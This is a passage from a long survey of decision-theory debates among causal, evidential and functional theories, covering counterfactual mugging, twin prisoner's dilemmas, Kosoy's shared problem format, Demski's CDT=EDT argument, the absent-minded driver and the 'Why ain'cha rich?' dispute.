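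The difficulty is greater if Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit may give "odd" and "even" a probability of 50% each, but a prior that includes all of mathematics gives one of them probability zero. The discussion under *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026) covers a further problem. To predict what the agent would do if the digit were different, Omega has to simulate her in a world where it is different. Omega can show her the other side of a coin, but she might work out the digit in her head, and nobody has a principled way to alter only that part of her thinking. In the 2021 conversation, Demski called the choice of prior "a basic problem" for UDT and asked whether realistic agents have a prior at all.

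A symmetric version of the game, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, seems to avoid the question. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse on heads, pay on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |

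Paying always beats never paying, however the coin lands and whatever its starting probability. In the discussion under *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, the essay's author replied that an agent who has seen heads does better still if she refuses now and would have paid on tails. A defender of paying answered that this policy works only half the time, and that someone who ignores tails after seeing heads will also ignore heads after seeing tails. Both have the arithmetic right. Refusing on heads and paying on tails is the best policy once the agent knows the coin landed heads, but before the toss it is worth only $4,950 on average. The symmetrical game shows that ignoring the other outcome can leave the agent worse off however the coin lands, but it doesn't establish whether she should judge policies from before the toss or after seeing the result.

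*You're Not One "You"* suggests treating them as the points of view of different people. Alice is offered a bet on a fair coin. If it lands heads, Bob gets $2, provided that Clare would pay $1 on tails. Alice cares about Bob and Clare equally, so she wants Clare to pay, because the bet is worth $0.50 on average. Clare cares only about herself, so once she has seen tails, it isn't irrational for her to refuse.

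The essay argues that the ordinary single-agent version has the same structure. Before the toss, the agent cares about all her possible futures, but once she has seen tails, she may care only about those still open to her. Her theory has to specify whose expected payoff to maximise. The fact that FDT agents do better on average can't settle this, because the average is calculated from Alice's position, and Clare can reasonably ask why she should adopt that position. The essay adds that defending EDT by how well it does by its own standard would be circular in the same way.

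### An algorithm or an individual

Yudkowsky and Soares tell an agent to treat her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. In the 2021 conversation, Scott Garrabrant of MIRI described the underlying view as "I am an algorithm", as opposed to "I am a physical object". Garrabrant thought most decision theorists hadn't really considered this view.

This view changes the twin prisoner's dilemma. If the agent is one of two people in separate rooms, there are four possible results, and she holds her twin's choice fixed when comparing her options. If p is her credence that her twin will cooperate, cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more. If the agent is the algorithm that both people are running, there is one choice with two possible results, $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each. Even a causal theorist would cooperate if she accepted this description, because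 the choice would determine both acts.

An essay on LessWrong concludes that saying FDT outperforms CDT here is misleading, because one theory is solving a problem with two agents and the other a problem with one. It compares this to two utilitarians who both think that only pleasure and pain matter but disagree about which creatures are conscious. They will often give different advice, but they don't disagree about ethical principles.

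To separate the possible disagreements, the essay uses a grid that Garrabrant proposed in the 2021 conversation. A theory can treat the agent as an individual or an algorithm, use causal or evidential reasoning, and either update on observations or not. This gives eight theories:

| Agent | Causal | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, updating | CDT | EDT |
| Individual, updateless | Updateless CDT | Updateless EDT |
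| Algorithm, updating | TDT | Algorithmic EDT |
| Algorithm, updateless | FDT | Close to Dai's UDT |

CDT and FDT differ in two respects, so a case in which they disagree may not show which difference is responsible. The result is easier to interpret when the theories differ in only one respect. For example, TDT and FDT disagree only about updating, so counterfactual mugging tests that difference. Updating can't explain why CDT and TDT disagree in the twin prisoner's dilemma, since neither twin observes anything before choosing.

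The grid also casts doubt on Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT does better than EDT in the smoking lesion problem. The LessWrong essay argues that an EDT agent who regarded herself as an algorithm would smoke too, since the statistics are about people who choose by other methods. FDT's advantage would then come from its conception of the agent, not from its use of interventions.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* divides the theories differently, recognising six because it treats "functional" as a third alternative to "causal" and "evidential". On this account, a functional theory calculates expected utility by intervening in a model that contains both logical and causal relations. Demski noted that one could expand the grid to twelve theories, since an agent might evaluate an act by one instance of herself, the same act by all her instances, or a policy.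 Demski also pointed out that an agent can't change her whole algorithm, only the policy it carries out.

These classifications matter for whether CDT and FDT address the same problem. TDT and CDT share a rule but differ on who is choosing in the eight-theory grid, while in the six-theory version they differ on the rule. Both classifications include the same facts about the twins, so the grid alone can't show that the theories address different problems.

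### Genetic decision theory

The LessWrong essay supports its argument with an invented rival, genetic decision theory, which holds that an agent is her genetic material, so identical twins are a single agent. If both twins in the prisoner's dilemma follow this theory, they cooperate and get $1,000,000 each, whereas twins who follow CDT get $1,000 each. Nobody would take this as a reason to identify people with their genes, so the essay concludes that good results in the twin prisoner's dilemma are no reason to identify people with algorithms either.

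Critics replied that anyone can check the genetic theory's claim. People who grew up with an identical twin know that twins sometimes choose differently. One commenter described a prisoner's dilemma in which the players have the same genes but follow different decision theories. The one who follows genetic decision theory cooperates and gets nothing, because her twin defects. Two copies of a deterministic program can't choose differently if they have the same input. On this view, whether two agents choose alike is an empirical question, and we can judge a decision theory by whether it represents the answer correctly.

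The essay agreed that the genetic theory has a bad conception of the agent, but only because it makes false predictions, and argued that defenders of FDT should therefore debate accuracy instead of winnings. It also denied that CDT makes a similar mistake. A causal theorist can recognise that the predictor's simulation is an exact copy of her and still not care, because she has no causal influence on it.

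This answer limits what the empirical reply can establish. Suppose studies show that identical twins make the same choice 90% of the time, and the agent has no reason to think she and her twin are unusual. According to EDT, cooperating is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and defecting is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. A causal theorist can accept the studies and still defect, because she holds her twin's choice fixed. More studies might change the 90%, but they wouldn't show whether she should hold her twin's choice fixed. The critics have a good objection to genetic decision theory because it gets the facts wrong, but CDT doesn't. If defenders of CDT and TDT can agree on everything about the twins and still recommend different acts, they seem to disagree more about how to choose than about which problem the agent faces.

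### When two processes run the same algorithm

FDT's advice depends on whether two agents are running the same algorithm, or algorithms similar enough for the output of one to settle the output of the other, and not just on whether they usually choose alike. MacAskill doubts that there is any objective fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means the same in both countries, the two machines are computing different functions. If it has the opposite meaning abroad, they are computing the same function in different notation. Nothing physical about the machines changes with the interpretation, so he thinks FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

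Stuart Armstrong replied that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that we can translate the states of one into those of the other, and that this is enough. If an agent says "one box" and her simulation says "une boîte", she should compare the case where both take one box with the case where both take two. The translation isn't arbitrary, because the predictor uses the simulation's output to decide whether to fill the box. This approach works well when the simulation is exact and the modeller knows how the predictor uses it.

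It helps less with agents who are merely similar. Levinstein and Soares concede that nobody has a full theory of when two procedures are similar enough. One participant in the discussion under *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argued that, without such a theory, FDT can reliably cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Sjölander asks critics of his framework to offer an alternative that defines "agent" just as unambiguously, and FDT doesn't yet have such a definition that covers near-copies.

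MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. In his example, a physical process such as a lesion affects both what people choose and whether the box is full, and FDT recommends taking both boxes. If the process gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a predictor who models the agent's reasoning, a tiny physical change must at some point switch FDT's recommendation to one box. A MIRI researcher replied that decisions often change abruptly, as when a hotel's price rises by a penny at a time and a traveller eventually switches to its competitor.

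But the traveller is almost indifferent when she switches. If the link between the agent and the predictor is all or nothing, and the predictor is 99% accurate, the advantage FDT assigns to one-boxing jumps from −$1,000 to $979,000 at a single step. The comparison with hotels works only if the link comes in degrees, or if the agent gradually becomes more confident that the link exists. Either would be a reasonable addition to FDT, but FDT's defenders would then need a way to measure how strong the link is.

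### Choosing and committing

MacAskill thinks FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT. He distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player who wants to win will follow rules of thumb such as not bringing out her queen too early. MacAskill reads CDT and EDT as criteria for judging acts. He thinks the usual argument for FDT, that agents who follow it get more utility, supports it as a decision procedure. Soares and Fallenstein sometimes write this way, as when they say they prefer to *construct* agents that follow the best policy.

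MacAskill suggests that causal theorists can answer both questions. On his "global" version of CDT, we can evaluate acts, characters and rules by their causal consequences. Defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, although a cooperator is the right sort of person to be if others can tell what she is like.

A 2026 forum post goes further and proposes that FDT is really a theory of commitment. Before she meets any predictors, an agent resolves always to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. She then pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and takes the left-hand box in Bomb. The post claims that this gives the same practical advice as FDT without making burning to death the rational choice, since the agent takes the box out of loyalty to her past self.

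Defenders of FDT don't accept that they have changed the subject. Demski replied to MacAskill that FDT evaluates the output of an algorithm given particular inputs. In Bomb, that output is the choice of a box. Demski also argued that causal and evidential theorists are in an awkward position, because if they could choose a procedure for handling future problems, they should often choose FDT by the standards of their own theories, whereas FDT is the best choice by its own standards. Demski thinks that distinguishing acts from procedures clarifies this argument but doesn't answer it, because the best procedure should lead to the best acts. Another reader turned the question of which agent to build into a criterion of rightness. On this reader's version of FDT, the right act is the one that would be performed by the agent you should build according to CDT.

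A causal theorist can resist this step by agreeing about which agent to build but denying that every act of that agent is right. Similarly, a general may want soldiers who never retreat without thinking that every refusal to retreat is wise.

It also matters when the agent makes the commitment. Before the predictor in Bomb runs her simulation, CDT recommends committing to the left-hand box, because the commitment will influence her prediction. Once the simulation has run, CDT recommends committing to the right-hand box, even if the agent hasn't looked yet. FDT recommends the left-hand box at both times, so the theories disagree only about commitments made after the simulation. One reply in defence of the commitment proposal is that hardly anyone has to worry about this, because nobody has been predicting us in enough detail to tell an agent who will make the commitment from one who already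 follows FDT. This is probably true of real people, but a modeller can stipulate that the predictor in Bomb made predictions in that much detail.

Somebody who has never made such a commitment can also face the bomb. In the discussion of MacAskill's critique, one participant observed that a selfish agent would have wanted to bind herself to the left-hand box before opening her eyes. The reply was that she hadn't done so, and could reasonably take the right-hand box given her selfish values. If FDT is only about which commitments to make, its defenders can accept this reply. If they say that she should still take the left-hand box, they are giving advice about the same act that CDT evaluates.

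## Stating one problem so that every theory can read it

When causal and functional theorists argue about Bomb or Newcomb's problem, each side usually works from its own model of the story, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models. Sjölander complains that decision theorists tend to treat causal diagrams as heuristics rather than formal mathematical objects, which makes it unclear how widely their conclusions apply. It might help if theorists wrote down the facts they share in a common format, and each then stated what else her rule needs.

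In 2025 the researcher Vanessa Kosoy presented a format of this kind at a conference on agent foundations. The shared part has four components:

- a set of possible histories, each of which describes everything relevant that might happen
- a set of policies
- a loss function, which gives a number for how bad each history is (utility with the sign reversed)
- for each policy, the set of histories in which the agent's behaviour fits that policy

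Counterfactual mugging shows how this works. Omega pays $10,000 on heads if the agent would have paid $100 on tails.

| History | Fits "pay"? | Fits "refuse"? | Probability if her policy is "pay" | Probability if her policy is "refuse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Omega gives $10,000 | Yes | Yes | 1/2 | 0 |
| Heads, Omega gives nothing | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1/2 |
| Tails, she pays | Yes | No | 1/2 | 0 |
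| Tails, she refuses | No | Yes | 0 | 1/2 |

On heads, Omega never asks for money, so nothing the agent does can conflict with either policy. The shared data include the histories, the losses and the two "fits" columns, but not the probabilities.

### What each theory needs in addition

FDT needs a probability distribution over histories for each policy, like the last two columns of the table. The distribution for a policy can give probability only to histories consistent with that policy. Kosoy calls these distributions logical counterfactuals. FDT selects the policy π that minimizes the expected loss Σ Q(h | π) × L(h), where Q(h | π) is the probability of history h under policy π and L(h) is the loss of h.

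CDT uses a formula of the same shape, but its distributions describe what adopting a policy would cause. To get them from an FDT problem, the modeller has to add the agent's beliefs about which policy she actually has, P(π′), and a causal interpretation, K(h | π′, π). The interpretation gives the probability of each history if an agent whose actual policy is π′ were to act on π instead. When π′ and π are the same policy, K has to equal Q. CDT's distribution for π is then:

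C(h | π) = Σ P(π′) × K(h | π′, π)

EDT requires a game tree, in which each decision point follows a particular earlier point and act. It also requires a single probability distribution over histories, which the modeller can get by averaging the FDT distributions, weighted by the agent's beliefs about her own policy. At each decision point, the agent conditions on having reached it and on acting in line with the policy she is considering. If that combination has probability zero, EDT gives no answer.

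The format therefore makes explicit that CDT and EDT, unlike FDT, need the agent's beliefs about herself as an input. Vignettes rarely state these beliefs.

### Three classes of problem

Kosoy calls a problem *formally causal* if any two policies give the same probability to every history that fits both. A simple example is a coin toss in which the agent can buy a raffle ticket if the coin lands tails. The heads history fits both "buy" and "don't buy", and has probability one half under each. Counterfactual mugging isn't formally causal, because the history in which Omega gives the agent $10,000 fits both "pay" and "refuse" but has probability one half under "pay" and zero under "refuse".

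A weaker condition covers counterfactual mugging. A problem is *pseudocausal* if two policies have the same distribution over histories whenever following one is certain to produce behaviour that also fits the other. In effect, what the agent would do in a situation of probability zero can't affect what happens. An agent whose policy is to pay Omega has a 50% chance of ending up in a history that conflicts with refusing, so the condition allows paying and refusing to have different distributions.

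The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem can break this condition. Suppose the predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take one box on finding it *empty*, and the agent always takes both boxes if it is full. If her policy is to take one box when the large box is empty, she finds it full, takes both and gets $1,001,000. This behaviour also fits the policy of taking both boxes whatever she sees, but an agent with that policy finds the large box empty and gets $1,000.

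This problem still belongs to Kosoy's widest class, the *stable* problems. A problem is stable if it has a policy, optimal by FDT's standard, such that any other policy certain to produce behaviour consistent with it is also optimal. Here the optimal policy is to take one box on finding the large box empty. The rival policy leads the agent to find the large box empty and take both boxes, which is inconsistent with the optimal policy, so the problem is stable.

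The usual transparent-box problem isn't stable. The predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take that box alone on finding it full, and anyone who finds it empty takes both boxes. A commenter on *Coherent Care*, an essay connected with the debate over updateless decision theory, recommends taking only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. An agent who would take both boxes if the large one were full always finds it empty. She then takes both, as the commenter recommends for that case, and ends up with $999,000 less than an agent who follows the whole policy.

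Kosoy defends pseudocausality as a natural requirement because no real agent is certain which problem she faces. If she observes something that her model gives probability zero, she should conclude that she is in a different problem. This is a good reason to doubt that the condition excludes many problems in practice. It also requires giving up the perfect predictor that many examples in the literature stipulate. If the predictor occasionally fills the box for a two-boxer, the usual transparent-box problem becomes pseudocausal.

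### When the theories agree

According to Kosoy, EDT and FDT give the same recommendation in every formally causal problem that has a game tree of the required kind. When there is a single decision point and the agent gives each policy a nonzero probability, the two theories agree because every policy consistent with a history gives that history the same probability. Averaging over policies therefore no longer distorts the result once the agent conditions on reaching the decision point and on her act.

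CDT also agrees with FDT in formally causal problems if, in addition, K(h | π′, π) equals Q(h | π). This means that, given the policy the agent is supposed to follow, the policy she actually has makes no difference.

The ordinary version of Newcomb's problem shows how much that condition matters. The agent observes nothing before choosing, so every history contains one act and fits exactly one policy. No history fits both, so there is nothing for the distributions to disagree about, and the problem is formally causal. But the usual causal reading links the prediction to the agent's *actual* policy and only her act to the supposed one. With 99% accuracy, the expected payoffs are:

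| Actual policy | Supposed policy | Probability that the box is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 99% | $990,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | 99% | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | 1% | $10,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | 1% | $11,000 |

FDT compares $990,000 with $11,000 because it uses only the rows in which the two policies match. CDT holds the actual policy fixed and finds that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever the agent believes about herself. Both theorists can accept every number in the table, so at least in this problem, they can agree on the problem statement and still disagree about which rows to compare.

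The name "formally causal" is slightly misleading because the condition concerns probabilities, not what influences what. A two-boxer can agree that Newcomb's problem satisfies it and still reject the causal interpretation under which CDT would agree with FDT. XOR Blackmail, by contrast, isn't formally causal, but CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay because, on the usual causal interpretation, the agent can't influence the termites.

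### A rule that needs less

Kosoy's own proposal, *disambiguative decision theory*, comes from infra-Bayesianism, an approach in which an agent's belief can be a set of probability distributions. To evaluate a policy, the agent adds up the losses under each distribution, counting only histories that fit the policy, and takes the largest total. It then chooses the policy whose largest total is smallest. The agent doesn't need to know which distribution goes with which policy.

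For counterfactual mugging, let the loss be $10,000 minus the payoff, and take the two distributions in the table above. For the policy of paying:

- The "pay" distribution gives 1/2 × $0 + 1/2 × $10,100 = $5,050.
- The "refuse" distribution gives 1/2 × $10,000 = $5,000, because the tails history in which she refuses doesn't count.

The largest total for paying is therefore $5,050. For refusing, the "pay" distribution gives $0 and the "refuse" distribution gives $10,000, so the largest total is $10,000. She should pay, as FDT recommends.

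Agreement with FDT always holds in formally causal problems, but in a stable problem Kosoy's theorem guarantees it only if the agent faces the problem enough times in succession. For example, if the predictor in the transparent boxes problem fills the box for 1% of two-boxers, a two-boxer in a single round will probably see an empty box and behave just as a one-boxer would. The chance that this happens in every round is about 37% over 100 rounds and below 1% over 500, so a long enough run almost always reveals the difference between the policies.

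Kosoy acknowledges that adding the same amount to every loss can change the rule's recommendation, even though it changes nobody's preferences. In a single round with the 1% predictor, if the loss is $1,001,000 minus the payoff, the largest total is $990,000 for both policies. If the modeller adds $1,000 to every loss, the totals are $990,990 for taking one box and $991,000 for taking both, so the rule recommends taking one box. Kosoy also describes an idealised version without this defect. It agrees with FDT in stable problems without repetition, at least in the sense that every policy it selects is optimal for FDT. But its recommendations can change abruptly when a probability changes very slightly, and Kosoy thinks this makes it incompatible with learning.

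### Coordinating with oneself

Kosoy invented a problem whose answer depends mostly on the agent's beliefs about herself. Omega tosses a fair coin, shows her the result, and offers three buttons. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that she would have pressed the same button had the coin landed the other way, and nothing otherwise.

FDT compares whole policies. Pressing A after either result guarantees $4, as does pressing B after either result, while pressing C after either result pays $3. But for CDT, pressing A after heads is worth $4 multiplied by the probability that she would press A after tails. This is better than C only if that probability is above 75%. If she thinks all nine policies are equally likely, A is worth about $1.33, so she presses C.

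Better self-knowledge doesn't necessarily help. Suppose she is 98% confident that she would press C after each result, and gives A and B 1% each. She values A at four cents, presses C as she expected, and gets $3. Another agent is 98% confident that she would press A after each result. She values A at $3.92, presses it, and gets $4. Both agents use the same decision rule, and each will find her beliefs confirmed.

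Kosoy says CDT and EDT agree in this problem. They do if the agent regards her choices after heads and after tails as independent, as in the examples above. But suppose she is sure she would press the same button after either result, with probabilities of 98% for C and 1% each for A and B. She still values A at four cents under CDT. Under EDT, she supposes she has pressed A after heads, infers that she would also press it after tails, and values A at $4. To get EDT's answer, the modeller must therefore specify how the agent thinks her two choices are correlated, as well as how likely she thinks each choice is.

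The same point applies to a companion example, in which the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against the choice she would have made had the coin landed the other way. Kosoy says that CDT and EDT both defect, whatever the agent believes about herself. This is right for CDT, but an EDT agent who is sure she would make the same choice however the coin landed seems to have a reason to cooperate.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that no sharp line separates decision theory from game theory when predictors make counterfactual predictions. In the three-button problem, the agent who sees heads and the agent who would have seen tails are like two players who can't communicate, and their game has several equilibria. CDT can leave them in the worst stable equilibrium, where each gets $3, even when everyone has the same complete description of Omega.

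### The absent-minded driver

Some problems are simple to state in Kosoy's shared format but have no game tree of the kind EDT requires. The standard example, which Aumann, Hart and Perry analysed, is a driver who comes to two motorway exits on his way home. The first exit leads somewhere unpleasant (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and missing both leads to a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

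In Kosoy's version, the driver sees the result of a coin toss at each exit, and his policy can depend on it. Always exiting is worth 0, and never exiting is worth 1. Exiting on heads and continuing on tails is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.25, so it is the best policy.

The problem is formally causal, since each sequence of tosses has the same probability under every policy that fits it, but it is difficult to represent as one of Kosoy's trees. The driver's policy has only two inputs, "I see heads" and "I see tails". If these are the decision points, "I see tails" can come after itself, because he may see tails, drive on and see tails again. Kosoy's trees don't allow such loops. Giving each exit its own decision points removes the loop, but then a policy could have the driver continue at the first exit and leave at the second, which he can't do because he can't tell the exits apart.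 An ordinary game tree would use an information set to mark them as indistinguishable, but Kosoy's trees have no equivalent.

EDT therefore also needs a theory of what probability the driver should assign to being at the first exit. CDT's counterfactuals match FDT's if the modeller restricts interventions to policies that an absent-minded driver could follow.

### Demski's case that CDT and EDT coincide

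Abram Demski reached a different kind of agreement by being strict about how modellers represent problems. For some years Demski argued that it is very hard to find a fair problem in which CDT and EDT disagree, and *CDT=EDT=UDT* reviews the assumptions behind this view:

- Every act has a probability above zero, perhaps because the agent occasionally explores at random.
- The problem is a causal graph in which observations influence the agent's state of knowledge, and that state influences her act.
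- Apart from any random exploration, her act depends on her state of knowledge alone.
- She knows what her state of knowledge is.

Given these assumptions, anything earlier that is correlated with the act is correlated only through her state of knowledge. Since she already knows that state, her act gives her no further evidence about anything it doesn't cause. Conditioning on the act and intervening on it then give the same probabilities, so CDT and EDT recommend the same act. This is a generalised tickle defence, with her whole state of knowledge in place of the desire to smoke.

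CDT and EDT can agree in Newcomb's problem under both Demski's assumptions and Kosoy's theorems, but on opposite choices. If the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's state of knowledge and can't foresee her random exploration, as Demski assumes, both theories recommend taking two boxes. In Kosoy's format, EDT recommends taking one box, and CDT does too if the causal interpretation makes the agent's actual policy irrelevant. EDT uses the same formula in both cases, but Demski's agent conditions on a state of knowledge that Kosoy's histories for Newcomb's problem leave out.

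Demski also gave an argument based on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them all. A CDT agent whose causal expectations differ from her conditional ones can be led to accept such a set. Demski came to doubt that this favours EDT in particular. The argument assumes that an agent's choices at different times should be consistent with each other, and EDT also violates this requirement in other problems. The requirement seems to support UDT more directly.

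The transparent boxes did more to change Demski's mind. If the predictor is perfect, taking both boxes after seeing the large one full has probability zero, even for an agent who sometimes explores at random. Experience doesn't help a learning agent either, because she never sees the result of taking both boxes when the large one is full. She can go on believing that the result would be wonderful or catastrophic, depending on her initial beliefs.

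One solution, as in Dai's discussion of Bomb, is for the agent to allow that she might be the predictor's simulation. Seeing a full box then doesn't make her certain what she will do, or even that the box is really full. But in Demski's causal graphs, agents treat whatever they observe as true, so she can't have this doubt. Jessica Taylor developed a different format that allows it, in which agents have no memory and may be uncertain where they are. If they use the *self-indication assumption*, which weights each situation by how often the agent expects to be in it, CDT can follow the policies that UDT recommends.

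For example, if the absent-minded driver can randomise as he likes, his best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he should be 60% confident that he is at the first. Leaving now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues at the first exit, he can expect 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, and if he continues at the second, he gets 1. Continuing now is therefore also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason under CDT to abandon the policy.

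A commenter on Demski's essay showed that CDT can also get stuck in a bad policy. If the payoffs are changed to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for missing both, the driver should never exit. But if his policy is always to exit, he knows that he is at the first exit, and that if he continued this once, he would leave at the second and get 0. CDT takes the rest of his behaviour as given, as it did with the three buttons, so he exits and gets 1. Wei Dai's comments led Demski to withdraw the title's claim that the theories are strictly equivalent. Demski no longer endorses the essay's direction, though most of its observations still stand.

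### Is the common statement neutral?

The part of Kosoy's format that every theory shares is neutral but incomplete. Like the grid of four payoffs in Newcomb's problem, it contains no probabilities, so none of the rules can give an answer. The modeller completes it by adding FDT's distributions, then derives the CDT and EDT versions from them.

In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can accept this by reading the distribution for "one box" as a record of how one-boxers fare, without agreeing that it describes what would happen if *she* took one box. Such a reading is harder to find for policies that nobody follows. Kosoy admits that nobody knows how to give logical counterfactuals a strict meaning, and calls FDT ill-defined in a deeper sense. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* also treats this as a big challenge for FDT. *Pragmatic FDT* avoids logical counterfactuals by starting from CDT's recommendation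 and then searching for equivalences between the agent's algorithm and others that someone could construct.

Despite this problem, Kosoy uses FDT as the "gold standard" for which policy is correct. A causal theorist won't accept that standard. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, defends taking both boxes even when they are transparent. For someone with this view, the theorem about stable problems shows that disambiguative decision theory can imitate FDT with less information, which is no reason to favor it. Kosoy later proposed dropping the comparison with FDT and testing instead whether agents would want to commit themselves in advance.

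An agent may be able to get some evidence about the missing distributions. Demski points out that she could run her own algorithm on observations she hasn't made and see what it returns. She could also notice that she never sees a full box in rounds when her algorithm would take both boxes on seeing one. From these two facts together, she could learn something about what follows from a policy she is not carrying out. Demski had not managed to turn this into a working method for learning counterfactuals.

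## Whether a decision theory can be scored on a fixed problem

Suppose causal, evidential and functional theorists have agreed on a statement of Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. They could then let people play it and count the money. If 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers play, and the results match the odds exactly, they look like this:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average payoff |
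|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

Many one-boxers think this settles the matter. They argue that a theory of rational choice is inadequate if it foreseeably leaves its followers worse off than people who choose differently, as CDT does here. Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the taunt aimed at two-boxers in Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981).

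### Riches for the irrational

Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the predictor had reserved it for the irrational and there was no million for two-boxers to take when they chose.

He then asked whether one-boxers have to accept this answer. It seems that a good enough predictor could reward irrational choices whichever theory of rationality is true, but Lewis found that one-boxers can consistently deny this. His proof imagines that the predictor changes sides. He now leaves the million only if he predicts the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard, and the agent knows it. Since $1,000 is a thousandth of the million, EDT favours one box if the million is more than 0.1 percentage points likelier given one box than given two. This leaves three possibilities:

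- EDT favours two boxes. One-boxing is then the irrational choice, so the million almost certainly comes with one-boxing, and EDT favours one box.
- EDT favours one box. The million then almost certainly comes with two-boxing, and EDT favours two boxes.
- EDT ranks the choices equally. Neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million. Two-boxing is then $1,000 better, and the choices aren't equal.

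All three are contradictory, so nobody could set up this problem. Some people suggested to Lewis that an agent who was certain she would take both boxes would escape the contradiction, because probabilities given one-boxing would be undefined. He replied that someone who is already certain what she will do has finished deliberating.

Under EDT, an agent has a reason to make a choice if they expect it to come with a fortune. An evidential theorist can therefore treat foreseeable poverty as a sign of irrationality, while a causal theorist can deny that it proves anything. Lewis called this a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* also argues that appeals to foreseeable poverty don't resolve the debate.

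Lewis's proof concerns what the agent expects when she chooses. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) points out that evidential theorists also tend to end up poor if both boxes are transparent. When they choose, they can already see what is in the boxes, so they no longer expect one-boxing to bring the million. But they could have predicted before they looked that they would end up poor, so a functional theorist can ask both causal and evidential theorists why they aren't rich.

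### Comparing people with the same opportunities

Two-boxers can cite the same table of results in their favor. Among people with a full box, two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers, as they did among people with an empty box. One-boxers have a higher average because 99% of them found a full box, compared with 1% of two-boxers.

*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. Erica thinks long-run riches are evidence of rationality, provided each person faces the same problem repeatedly and always answers it the same way. Chloe replies that comparing the riches of one-boxers and two-boxers is unfair, because the two groups had different opportunities. She eventually concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth people create in the long run, not how much they have.

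A simple way to measure the wealth an agent creates would be to take what the agent got and subtract what it would have got by choosing differently. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would say that every two-boxer creates $1,000 and every one-boxer destroys $1,000. A functional decision theorist would say that a typical two-boxer destroys $999,000, because one-boxing would have earned a million. The measure depends on the counterfactuals that the two theorists already disagree about.

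The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Someone who sees a million in a transparent box does better by following CDT than FDT, and so does someone who sees an empty box. Schwarz grants that FDT agents do better in another sense, because they are more likely to find the million.

Medical researchers face a similar question about which patients to compare. It often makes sense to compare patients who were equally ill before treatment. But if a drug works by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure afterwards would hide its benefit. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box were settled before the act, so a researcher studying the effects of acts should compare people whose boxes had the same contents. But if she is studying the effects of decision theories people adopted before the prediction, the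 contents are one of those effects.

Greene makes this distinction by describing different experiments. The figures below assume a 99% accurate predictor and, in the first row, a box that is full half the time:

| What the experimenter varies | What she holds fixed | Average for one box | Average for both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act doesn't cause, including the prediction | $500,000 | $501,000 |
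| The act | Only things about which the act is no evidence | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| The agent's theory, before the prediction | Everything the theory doesn't cause | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The first experiment suits a causal theorist and the second an evidential one. Greene favours the third, and thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is mainly about what to vary, not how to define expected utility. Lack of ability, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, but Greene finds it odd to count rationality as another obstacle.

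This is a reasonable motive for choosing the third experiment, but the experiment can't show that it was the right one to run. Greene accepts that people who care only about the effects of acts face no puzzle, since they can admit that rational people sometimes end up worse off.

Theorists who want to score whole theories can also disagree about the results. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, her decision theory could not have caused it. Greene thinks an experiment on this case would measure the process that produced the agent, not the quality of her decisions. FDT still recommends one-boxing if the predictor modelled her procedure.

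It can also be difficult to specify the agent's options. In Ahmed's Random Coin, CDT advises a man not to pay $1 for a coin that Death can't predict. Greene suggests a reply for causal theorists who think the man's deliberation ends in a tie between Damascus and Aleppo. He has to break the tie somehow, they can say, so his real options are a free tiebreaker that Death can predict and a $1 tiebreaker that Death can't. CDT then recommends paying. Whether half of the people who follow CDT survive this problem therefore depends on whether "go to Damascus" and "go to Aleppo" are among their options.

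### Each theory's own measure

Each decision theory recommends the act that is best according to its own conditionals, so each gets the highest possible score when those conditionals are used to evaluate it. Caspar Oesterheld has similarly argued that CDT and EDT have no common performance metric.

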